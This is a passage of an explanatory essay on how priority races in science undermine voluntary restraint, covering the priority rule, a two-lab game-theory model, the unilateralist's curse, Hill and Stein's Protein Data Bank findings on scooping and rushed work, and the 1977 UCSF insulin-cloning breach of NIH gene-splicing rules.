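# How races to be first undermine voluntary restraint in research

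## Why being first is rewarded and what restraint costs

In science, priority means recognition as the first to make or publish a discovery. Jobs, grants and prizes follow from it, so teams that want the same result often compete to reach it first, in what is called a priority race. A team is scooped when a rival publishes the same result, or a very similar one, a little earlier.

Scientists also sometimes hold back, for example because they fear that an experiment will release a dangerous organism or think it is too early to try a technique on people. Voluntary restraint is a decision by scientists, individually or together, not to do, speed up or publish certain work when no law requires them to hold back. It therefore depends a good deal on what each lab expects the others to do.

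Voluntary restraint is harder to maintain when a lab that waits can lose the credit to a lab that does not. Gene-splicing researchers faced this problem in the 1970s, and influenza researchers, embryo editors and AI companies have faced it since. When somebody breaks the restraint, the race may be the cause, but money, carelessness or an honest belief that the danger is small could each have led to the same breach. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what the race adds, which depends on why science rewards being first.

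### The priority rule

Credit for a discovery goes to whoever reports it first, and later finders get little or nothing. Philosophers and economists call this the priority rule. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. He observed that anyone may use a published law or theorem without permission or payment, so the discoverer's only property in it is other people's recognition of having found it. Merton therefore attributed the bitterness of priority disputes to the value that science as an institution places on originality, which scientists learn to share, rather than to vanity.

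Merton also held that science would suffer if it repeatedly failed to give credit where it was due. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) point out in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* that he left it unclear how. Economists have since offered an answer. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, connected the priority rule with the scientist's duty to disclose, and they returned to the subject in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). Barba Navaretti and colleagues draw on that work and set out the argument step by step.

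Knowledge is hard to sell because a buyer has to see a finding to judge it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Any number of people can use a theorem at once without using it up, so restricting access to it is wasteful. For both reasons, public bodies fund much basic research. But funders cannot see how hard a scientist works, and results depend partly on luck, so a scientist on a fixed fee could do little and then say that the problem was hard. Other people can check a finding once it is public, so rewards have to be tied to findings rather than effort.

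The reward for a discovery usually goes only to the first to publish, because afterwards nobody can easily tell how far behind the others were. A laggard could copy the result and claim to have reached it independently. Barba Navaretti and colleagues remark that science, unlike tennis tournaments, usually does not pay the runner-up. They allow exceptions, since people hear about half-finished work. For example, the biologist Peter Medawar was sure that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, somebody else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling and almost certainly very soon. A scheme that paid only winners would ruin anyone who kept losing, so universities also pay a salary, typically for teaching, whether or not the research succeeds, and being first earns a bonus on top of it.

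The rule also gets results published. A scientist who wants the credit has to give up exclusive possession of the finding, which lets other people build on it and critics look for mistakes. Scientists in a race therefore have good reason to publish quickly, whereas a company that lives off an invention has good reason to keep it secret. But scientists still keep partial results to themselves, for fear that a rival will use them to reach the more important result.

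The philosopher Michael Strevens found a further benefit of the priority rule in how it distributes researchers among projects. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) treats any reward scheme as a way to spread people and money over competing research programmes. In much of science, a second success is worth little to society, as when a second team finds a gene that has already been found. If reward should follow benefit, the second team should get little, however close behind it was. The rule also gives a young scientist choosing between a crowded approach and a neglected one some reason to consider the neglected one, because every extra competitor lowers the chance of being first.

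The priority rule may not spread teams across projects in the best way. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin that competing teams tend to choose less varied projects than would be best for society. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) challenges the assumption in Strevens's defence of the rule that findings replicate. Where findings often fail to replicate, a second team's confirmation is very valuable, but the priority rule gives almost no credit for it.

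Complaints about haste are much older than this literature. Hill and Stein (2025) recall in *Race to the Bottom* that Darwin thought naming a species after its first discoverer rewarded careless work. In August 2012, Scientific American's *Intense Competition among Scientists Has Gotten out of Hand* credited the rule that rewards being first with encouraging quick problem-solving and open sharing, but blamed its winner-take-all side for secrecy, sloppiness and dishonesty, and pointed to a steep rise in retractions for fraud or error. This is weak evidence against the rule itself, because research money was tightening over the same years, as the essay acknowledges, and retractions can also rise because journals look harder.

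The case for rewarding whoever is first is that outsiders cannot observe effort or intention, so they cannot reward either. This also puts a lab that holds back at a disadvantage, because if it comes second after running every safety check, it looks just like a lab that came second because it was slow.

### What holding back costs

How much a lab gives up depends on the kind of restraint. A lab that refuses to do an experiment at all gives up any chance of credit for it. This loss can be smaller than it sounds, since the lab can move its people and money to the next-best project, and a lab that declines early has put little into the experiment. A lab that has built its equipment and trained its students around one question loses far more.

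The risk of delaying research depends on how close a lab's rivals are. A lab that waits three months loses only that time if no rival is within a year of the result, but it probably loses the race if a rival is two weeks behind. A moratorium is an agreed pause on a kind of research, meant to last until some condition is met. It should put each lab at less of a disadvantage than waiting alone, because when every lab stops for the same three months, they all keep their places, and the delay mainly harms whoever was waiting for the result. This works only if every lab stops, which a lab on the other side of the world may find hard to check.

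A lab that withholds a finding entirely gives up the most, because it has already done the work and priority comes only with disclosure. Its silence may also achieve very little. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission releases more neutrons than it takes to trigger it, which made an enormously powerful chain reaction possible. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, relate that he at first vowed to tell no one. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. Silence like Rotblat's protects the public only as long as everyone else keeps silent too. A lab that publishes the finding but leaves out the method keeps some claim to priority, though a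 weaker one, since readers cannot check the work.

An embargo, an agreement to keep a finished result quiet until a set day or hour, is the least demanding form of restraint. A lab that observes one only delays its announcement, at the risk that a rival announces in the meantime. But when a lab breaks an embargo, colleagues know immediately and can see whom to blame, whereas a skipped safety step may stay hidden for years or forever.

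### Two labs and one norm

An invented example, much simpler than anything economists publish, quantifies the incentive to finish first. Two equally good labs are after the same result, and the credit for it is worth V in total. The first lab to finish gets a share w of the credit, where w is between one half and one, and the second gets the remaining 1 − w. (Hill and Stein's model also gives the winner more than the runner-up.) The priority premium is the extra credit the first lab gets compared with the second, which is (2w − 1)V.

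A norm forbids two competing labs from taking a shortcut, such as working without the agreed containment. If only one lab takes the shortcut, it finishes first but also faces a sanction, c. The sanction is whatever a researcher expects to lose by breaking the norm, such as funding, publication, reputation or liberty.

Suppose the rival keeps the norm. A lab that keeps it too has an even chance of either place, and expects half of V. If it breaks the norm it gets wV − c. The gain from breaking is therefore

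wV − c − V/2 = (w − ½)V − c.

Now suppose that the rival breaks the norm. A lab that keeps it comes second for certain and gets (1 − w)V. If it breaks the norm as well, the race is even again and it expects V/2 − c. The gain from breaking is

V/2 − c − (1 − w)V = (w − ½)V − c,

exactly as before. So whenever c is below (w − ½)V, breaking pays whether or not the rival breaks, and a lab gains nothing by finding out what the rival intends.

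That threshold is half the priority premium. With V = 100, it is 50 if the winner takes everything but only 10 if w = 0.6. Economists have measured the premium for protein scientists, so w can be estimated. The sanction is an expected loss, so a penalty of 100 that falls on one offender in ten counts as 10. That is enough to hold the norm in place at w = 0.6 but far too little when the winner takes everything.

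The example favors the shortcut by assuming that it guarantees victory. If the shortcut only raises a lab's chance of finishing first from one half to a higher probability q, the threshold falls to (2q − 1)(w − ½)V. At q = 0.75, the sanction needs to be only half as large as when victory is certain.

In the example so far, a breach harms nobody. Now suppose each breach also causes an expected harm of 5 to both labs, perhaps through an accident that would shut down the whole field. Let V be 100, w be 0.8 and the sanction be 10. One lab's expected result is then as follows.

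| | Rival keeps the norm | Rival breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps the norm | 50 | 15 |
| Lab breaks the norm | 65 | 30 |

In either column, the lab gains 15 by breaking the norm, and its rival has the same incentive. Both break it, and each ends up with 30 instead of 50, with no advantage over the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and there are fuller models of the same problem for AI developers. Each breach does 10 of damage to the two labs together, but the lab responsible bears only 5 of it. The table leaves out people outside the labs, who might bear most of the harm.

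Giving the second team a larger share of the credit would reduce the incentive to break the norm. Journals can help by offering scoop protection, a promise not to reject a paper because a rival published the same result shortly before. Preprints, papers that scientists post publicly before peer review, may help too. If runners-up go without credit because nobody can tell them from copyists, the date on a preprint makes them easier to tell apart. But at w = ½, where both teams get equal shares, a lab gains nothing by breaking the norm or by being quick, which brings back the problem of the idle scientist on a fixed fee.

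Raising the expected sanction, c, changes the other side of the inequality. Because c is the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed, a severe penalty does very little if nobody can detect the breach, and better inspection may deter more breaches than harsher punishment.

Rivals can also agree to announce their results together and share the credit. For those teams, this sets w at one half and removes the reason for a last-minute sprint. They have to know about each other first, which is hard in secretive fields.

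The last way to make restraint easier is to agree on it before any lab has a lead. Suppose that two labs have both kept the norm, the winner takes all, and one lab has pulled far enough ahead to have a 90 per cent chance of finishing first. A pause long enough for the other lab to catch up would cut the leader's chance to 50 per cent and raise its rival's by the same 40 points. If they had agreed on the same pause at the outset, neither would have given up any of its chance of winning. Once there is a leader, the call for a pause is also likely to come from the lab that is behind, and the leader will have reason to doubt its motives.

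### When the most optimistic scientist decides

A scientist can break a restraint without caring about credit. Bostrom and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people who want only what is best for everyone can each act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous method. They disagree about whether acting would do more good than harm, because each has an imperfect estimate. The person with the most optimistic estimate goes ahead, even if everyone else holds back.

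If each of N scientists has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they err independently, the chance that at least one of them proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for a project whose true value is −1, assuming the scientists' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone scientist would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four scientists, the chance that at least one does so is about one half, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. The scientists in the model are not biased towards action, and the average of their estimates would be roughly right, but the project goes ahead if even one estimate is positive.

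In a race, two labs can agree completely about the danger and still both break the norm, as the two-lab example shows. Under the unilateralist's curse, nobody needs to be first, and a scientist would be just as pleased if someone else did the good deed. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Splitting the credit won't stop an altruist who has misjudged the risk. Pooling the evidence may well change that altruist's mind, but it won't stop two labs that already agree on the danger and want the prize.

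Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that scientists discount their own estimates of a project's value. In one example, where the errors in these estimates are as large as the real differences between projects, a lone scientist may act on any estimate above zero, but two should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on one above 1. Another option is for the group to leave the decision to a common procedure. Their example is the moratorium of 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. It held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues present the moratorium as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but it would also have worked against a race, because the labs stopped together.

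The curse can also set off a race. Once a sincere optimist goes ahead, every other lab faces a rival that has broken the norm, and the right-hand column of the table applies even to people who would have preferred to wait. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that rewards for being first can worsen the curse. Scholars before the Enlightenment were plausibly too reluctant to act alone, which kept the curse in check. Honours and prizes now go to those who are original or first, and that reluctance may have largely disappeared from science.

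A scientist who breaks a rule may honestly think it needless, or may be racing a rival. The way to distinguish them is to ask whether the scientist would have kept the rule had the rival not been so close. What the scientist said at the time about the danger is weak evidence, because anyone who wants the prize has a motive to believe that the danger is small.

People disagree about how much the curse matters in practice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice, since a good deal of progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted to stop them. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's peers with access to the Pentagon Papers, for example, would presumably have voted against leaking them. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises that concession. But the original paper suggests that people may remember successful defiance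 better than the failures, and that even if acting alone has done good on balance, it may have done so by offsetting a tendency to defer too much.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks when it matters in practice. In his example, a researcher competing with many others uses a computer program to find a promising malaria drug, and the program also flags possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. He reserves the concern for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future artificial intelligence in all three categories. He also gives the example of leaded petrol, where nobody was in place to correct a designer's mistake because governments in the 1920s had no effective way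 to catch and regulate pollution.

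## How racing changes the work of protein scientists

How much a lab can gain by cutting corners in a race depends on the priority premium, the extra reward for finishing first. Economists have measured this premium most carefully in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated what a team loses by finishing second. In *Race to the Bottom*, they asked whether the fear of finishing second makes scientists do worse work. Both papers use an archive that reveals, years later, races that the competitors often did not know about.

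### Finding races in the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what it does in the body. To find the shape, most structural biologists grow the protein into crystals, expose the crystals to X-rays and build a model of the atoms that fits the pattern of scattered X-rays. Two labs working on the same protein are trying to get the same result, because there is one right answer. Two economists studying the minimum wage, by contrast, may use such different data and methods that neither scoops the other.

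Journals require structural biologists to deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before publishing it. This public archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 150,000. It records the date of each deposit but keeps the structure hidden, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out. That usually takes two to six months. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure. It therefore includes structures from teams that lost a race and never published, which a search of the journals would miss.

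Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams had each deposited the same protein, or a very similar one, before either structure became public. The team whose structure came out first won. They left out near-ties, where the two releases were less than two weeks apart. This left 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving just under 5 per cent of all projects.

In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on an enzyme and its partner protein in February 2012, seven months before a rival team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden did. Irvine's structure became public that June and Leiden's in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

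Each team in such a race has finished its work without seeing the other's result. If luck alone decides who comes out first, any difference in how the two papers fare must come from the order. Teams from the top 50 universities won somewhat more than half their races and teams in Asia won less than half, so luck did not decide everything. But the teams' past records predicted only about 6 per cent more citations for the winners than for the losers, and adjusting for the teams' backgrounds barely changed the results.

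### What the runner-up loses

Scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years than the papers that beat them, or about 44 per cent of the pair's total. Many economic models of such races assume that the loser gets nothing. Of the winning projects, 88 per cent led to a paper, and being scooped lowered that rate by less than three percentage points. Scooped teams were, however, about 20 per cent less likely to publish in one of ten leading journals.

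Scooped papers lose citations mostly because they appear in less prestigious journals. When both teams published, the scooped paper received 16 per cent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Some scooped papers reached *Science*, *Nature* or other leading journals, but 90 per cent of those were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Editors therefore have considerable control over the premium for being first, and some journals now offer scoop protection.

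The loss also depends on how late the second team is. Teams within a month of the winner lost no citations on average, while those about eight months behind lost roughly half. Some of the slower teams may have had weaker papers or chosen to revise them, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

Reputation also affects how the citations are split. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one took 65 per cent of the pair's citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one took only 46 per cent. Winning still raised either lab's share by 11 points, from 35 to 46 per cent for the obscure lab and from 54 to 65 per cent for the well-known one, so obscure labs have about as much to gain from winning as anyone else.

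Losing a race does only modest harm to most scientists' careers. Over the next five years, the losers were 2 per cent less likely than the winners to publish anything in the life sciences, and those who carried on published about as many papers. Their later papers received 20 per cent fewer citations. The harm was greater for scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less. Their later papers received 34 per cent fewer citations, and they were 12 per cent less likely to publish again within five years.

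These figures describe teams that had already finished. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after depositing, and they often broadened the paper, for example by adding more structures or studying what the protein does. They still received 28 per cent fewer citations than the winners. A team that gave up before depositing anything does not appear in the archive, and it may have lost all its work.

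### What scientists expect to lose

In September 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. They asked how likely it was that somebody would scoop the project before publication, and what would happen if a rival published the same result in *Science*. The 822 who replied were much too pessimistic.

| | Scientists' average guess | Measured, all cases | Measured, similar cases |
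|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival scoops the project | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after that | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

The last column covers races closer to the one in the survey question. In these races, one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, and the other learned it had been scooped soon after depositing its structure. Some of the remaining gap may arise because scientists count any paper that makes their main point first as a scoop, whereas the archive shows only rival structures of nearly the same protein. Only 9 per cent of the scientists who received the survey answered it, and those who worried more about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why scientists expected to lose almost three times as many citations as scooped teams lost.

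In the two-lab example, a lab gains by breaking a norm when the expected sanction, c, is below (w − ½)V, where w is the winner's share of the credit. Let V, the credit for both papers together, be 100. The measured citation shares put w at 0.56, so the threshold is about 6. The scientists in the survey expected the losing paper to get 41 citations for every 100 that went to the winner, which makes w about 0.71 and the threshold about 21.

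An expected sanction of 10 would therefore deter a lab that knew the real shares, but not one that had the fears reported in the survey. Labs act on what they believe, so 21 is probably the better guide to their behaviour. If so, telling scientists the real shares might weaken the incentive to cut corners, and would cost almost nothing. Hill and Stein hope that their results will provide this reassurance.

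Citations are only a proxy for credit, though. Scientists also want jobs, grants, prizes and the satisfaction of being first, and some of these may go entirely to the winner. A hiring committee that cares only about the *Science* paper would push the threshold well above 6, towards the 50 of a winner-takes-all race.

### Why promising projects get less time

The premium matters even where there is no rule to break, because a scientist in a race has to decide when to stop improving the work and publish. *Race to the Bottom* models two scientists who have the same idea. Each decides how much to spend on starting the project, for instance on growing a usable crystal, and spending more makes success more likely. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work before publishing. Extra time improves the result, but with diminishing returns, and it gives the rival longer to publish first.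 Neither scientist knows whether or when the other has succeeded in starting.

A scientist with no rival would stop once the result was improving no faster than r, the rate at which she discounts rewards that come later. A possible rival makes her stop sooner. With the credit again split w to 1 − w, the stopping point that Hill and Stein derive satisfies

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(2w − 1) / (Δ[2w − g(2w − 1)]).

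Here m is the time spent on the work, Q(m) is its quality, g is the chance that the rival has also started, and Δ is the longest possible gap between their starting dates. The left-hand side is the proportional rate of improvement, which falls as the work goes on, so the scientist stops earlier if the right-hand side rises. A higher chance of a rival raises it, as does a larger share for the winner. If both scientists get equal shares, the second term disappears and she works as long as she would have alone.

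If the rival is certainly in the race and could have started up to a year earlier or later, the second term reduces to 2w − 1. Competition then has the same effect as discounting future rewards by an extra 12 per cent a year if we use the measured citation shares, or 42 per cent if we use the shares that scientists expect.

A promising project offers a bigger reward, so both scientists spend more on getting started and are more likely to both succeed in starting. Each therefore expects a rival and stops sooner. As a result, scientists rush most on the most important questions. Someone who cared only about the knowledge, not who produced it, would have both scientists work as long as each would alone.

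### Evidence of hurry

To test the model, Hill and Stein took the first structures of 20,434 proteins and predicted how many citations each would attract. They used only what scientists could have known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

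Outside a group of publicly funded consortia, the promising proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race. Labs also took over two months less to go from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, and these structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. The quality score combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the model and data set aside for checking, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The archive calculates or checks these measures itself, so labs cannot inflate their own scores.

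Promising proteins might be harder to solve, but allowing for their size, which strongly affects quality, reduced the gap by only a tenth. Size does not capture every kind of difficulty, so Hill and Stein turned to the consortia known as structural genomics groups, whose job was to map as wide a variety of protein shapes as possible. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other labs, so they had less reason to care about being first.

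The structural genomics groups also did worse work on promising proteins, but the decline was much smaller. Between unpromising and promising proteins, quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations more in other labs than in these groups. Hill and Stein call this a conservative lower bound for the effect of competition, because the groups may have raced a little too. It is a lower bound only if promising proteins were harder to the same degree for everyone, which is uncertain because the groups mostly chose smaller and less studied proteins. However, both kinds of lab did about equally good work on the least promising proteins, where the groups should also have done better if their only advantage had been better equipment.

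Hill and Stein's result for proteins that had actually been in a race fits less well. Labs had spent about five months less on these proteins, but the quality was practically the same as for others. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, who may not exist, and that recorded races are a poor guide to those expectations. They therefore used the difference between human proteins, which attract more races, and those of other species, and found the expected loss of quality. But human proteins may differ in other ways that affect quality, so the comparison with structural genomics groups is more convincing.

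The best evidence that competition itself causes the hurry comes from an experiment in a survey that Hill and Stein ran in May and June 2023. They randomly assigned scientists to imagine a project that almost certainly had a competitor or one that almost certainly had none. Among 309 structural biologists, those with a competitor expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Those with a competitor also planned fewer checks, such as repeating the main experiment, but their score for care was only 3.4 per cent lower.

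When scientists imagined a rival, they planned to spend about a third less time on the project but to do almost as much checking. Perhaps scientists in a race mostly work longer hours and put other projects aside. They may also be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip a check. In a wider sample of 8,237 researchers, a rival shortened the planned work in every field, from ecology to optics, and reduced the planned checking in most of them. Structural biologists are unusual mainly in how strongly they associate promising projects with rivals.

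### What it costs to do the work twice

Later teams had recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing by the time the best version of each protein was in the archive. But a better structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment, so the later team has to pay for nearly everything again, which costs more than if the first team had taken more time.

Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming each structure costs $120,000. The range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if the cost per structure could be anywhere from $80,000 to $160,000. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

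The top of the range is probably too high, because it includes every repeated structure, whether or not it was better than the first. Scientists also return to a known protein for other reasons, such as to see it attached to a different molecule. The bottom of the range counts only improved structures, but some of those improvements might have come anyway as techniques advanced. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the harm from delay. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. This delay matters for medicine because more than a third of the first structures from ordinary labs were too blurred to meet a proposed standard for designing drugs. Hill and Stein offer the total only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

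Structural genomics groups show that funders can pay for good work without making priority the main reward. The American programme that funded many of them cost nearly $1 billion between 2000 and 2015. But its scientists knew which kinds of structures were missing, and an archive scored every structure they added. A funder would find it much harder to pay scientists to fill gaps in a field where nobody can list the open questions in advance.

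### Hurried work and broken norms

None of this evidence concerns safety. A scientist who publishes a blurred structure breaks no rule and faces no sanction beyond some embarrassment. Anyone can look up the score and another lab can redo the work, but repeating an experiment can't undo a laboratory accident. Scientists who save two months on a crystal might still refuse to risk other people's lives. The Protein Data Bank gives a fair idea of what labs gain by being first, and good reason to think that they hurry to get it, but it has no data on how they weigh that gain against a danger or a punishment.

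Structural biologists once had a norm of restraint. Hill and Stein recount that in the field's early days, a lab that had crystallised a protein would announce it, often in print, and other labs would usually leave that lab to work out the structure. In their model, this arrangement is close to ideal, because labs compete to crystallise the protein, an uncertain step where a second attempt is useful, and the winner can then take as long as the work needs.

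The custom of leaving a rival's protein alone lapsed as the field grew and fewer structures remained unsolved. More competitors meant more temptation to ignore the custom, but it was also harder to enforce once people in the field no longer all knew one another. It is unclear from the history how much each cause contributed. Structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on, so a lab willing to follow the custom would often not know which proteins to avoid.

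## Breaches of the gene-splicing rules in 1977 and 1980

The researchers who began splicing genes in the 1970s feared that they might create a dangerous organism, a risk that rushed work on a protein structure does not carry. They worked first under a moratorium and then under federal safety rules. There are two known breaches of those rules. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a forbidden piece of DNA while racing to clone the insulin gene, and in 1980 a doctor from Los Angeles tried gene therapy on two patients without permission. A patent lawsuit later brought the insulin team's notebooks and letters into court, so historians can follow the team's conduct almost day by day.

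### A voluntary pause and the rules that replaced it

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan on a summer course, an instructor feared that the bacteria might spread harmful genes and phoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg's laboratory dropped the experiment. By 1973, however, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had a practical way to splice genes and copy them in bacteria.

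In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria a type of drug resistance that their species did not already have, and the other was joining genes from animal viruses to the DNA that carries genes into bacteria (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The letter only urged caution about experiments with other animal DNA.

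The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US government commission on bioethics, reports no known violation, though the pause was voluntary and had no inspectors, so a laboratory could have broken it secretly. The laboratories lost fairly little by waiting, because the pause was short, applied to all of them and left them plenty of other work. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, recounts that during these years Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard and Frederick Sanger's in England developed fast ways to read DNA, for which the two men later shared a Nobel Prize.

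Competition for credit continued during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Two of their co-authors refused to sign away their own claims as inventors. Yi also found a memo about a meeting with Stanford's biochemists, who worried about how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to go slow.

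In June 1976, after Asilomar, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued guidelines for all the gene-splicing research it paid for. They graded laboratories from P1, close to ordinary practice, to P4, the standard of a military germ-warfare laboratory, and set the grade that each kind of experiment needed. They also restricted which carriers researchers could use to get DNA into bacteria. A new carrier needed approval from an advisory committee and then separate certification by the NIH director.

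The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the advisory committee, thinks researchers complied partly because they knew they could lose their grants for a breach. He makes the point in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines, but according to Cook-Deegan they followed them.

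### Why researchers wanted pBR322

The usual carriers were plasmids, small rings of DNA that are separate from a bacterium's chromosome and are copied as the bacterium multiplies. To clone a gene, a researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, inserts the gene into the gap and puts the plasmid back into a bacterium, whose descendants all carry a copy. Most attempts fail because many bacteria never take up a plasmid and many plasmids close up again without the gene, so the researcher has to pick out the few successes.

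Francisco Bolivar and Raymond Rodriguez, two researchers in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, designed a plasmid called pBR322 that made this much easier. It carried genes for resistance to penicillin and tetracycline. Penicillin would kill any bacteria without the plasmid. A new gene inserted in the right place would disrupt the tetracycline-resistance gene, so bacteria carrying it would stop growing in tetracycline but would not die. Many enzymes could also cut pBR322, so researchers could choose where to insert a gene.

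Bolivar and Rodriguez also expected pBR322 to be safer than older plasmids because it was less likely to pass from one bacterium to another. Tests confirmed this, but the results did not arrive until May 1977. That January, NIH had certified only two older plasmids for work with mammalian genes, and the UCSF insulin team had already failed with one of them. Two better plasmids from Boyer's laboratory, pMB9 and pBR322, were still awaiting certification, and the team wanted to use pBR322.

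### Three teams under different rules

Diabetics at that time injected insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions. Bacteria that carried the human insulin gene might make human insulin instead. The gene was fairly small, which made it a good test of the new methods. By 1976 three groups were working on it.

At UCSF, the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman were working together. Gilbert led the group at Harvard. Both teams began with rats and used natural material. They extracted messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins, and copied it back into DNA. This method could teach them much about how genes work, but it was subject to the NIH guidelines. For rat genes, the guidelines required them to control the laboratory's air, change clothes and monitor waste. For human genes, they would need a P4 laboratory, and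 there were hardly any outside the military.

The third group was at the City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, where the chemist Keiichi Itakura built genes from commercially available chemicals. Genentech, which Boyer had founded with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, funded the work. The guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so this group needed only minimal precautions, even for a human gene. The exemption made some sense, because scientists, Yi explains, thought animal DNA the most hazardous kind since it might harbour dormant tumour viruses, and a gene assembled piece by piece is unlikely to contain a hidden virus.

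The Harvard team also faced local rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned recombinant DNA research while its citizens and council debated the danger, and lifted the ban only in early 1977.

### What happened at UCSF in 1977

Boyer asked NIH to approve pBR322 in December 1976. The advisory committee met from 15 to 17 January 1977 and approved it provisionally, but wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned Rodriguez from a conference in Miami to say that the committee had approved the plasmid. Rodriguez phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Goodman's laboratory who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich told Rutter that he meant to go ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking. According to Yi, the work began on 16 January. Peter Seeburg, also in Goodman's laboratory, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

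At a laboratory meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and some of his colleagues learned that NIH had not certified the plasmid pBR322. By then they had clones, colonies of bacteria that each carried a piece of rat DNA. They made no new clones but kept growing the existing ones and searching them for the insulin gene. On 1 March the head of NIH's recombinant DNA office, William Gartland, made it clear to Goodman at a meeting in Utah that nobody was allowed to use the plasmid. A day later Ullrich confirmed that one of the clones contained the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

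Goodman told Rutter about the problem on 4 March. Around the middle of the month, Rutter phoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH, and they agreed that the team would destroy the clones and make no formal report. Rutter later testified that he had meant the conversation "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". According to Rutter and Goodman, Ullrich told them he had destroyed the clones on 19 March. But in letters they sent each other by registered post that month, Rutter and Goodman dated the destruction to 5 March. They also wrote that they had kept the purified DNA from the clones, because the experiments were already done and the DNA itself was not dangerous.

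NIH certified pMB9 on 18 April, and the team repeated the cloning with it. Only three weeks later, on 9 May, Rutter sent *Science* a paper describing the work as done with pMB9. He and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning pBR322. The university applied for a patent four days later.

The chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee, David Martin, learned of the affair in May through rumours passed on by a technician. He raised it with the committee in June, but its members heard too little to realise that anyone had broken a rule. Gartland apparently heard of it only on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, phoned him with questions. Wade's article appeared on 30 September. By then pBR322 was legal to use, since NIH had certified it on 7 July.

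### How far the breach was inadvertent

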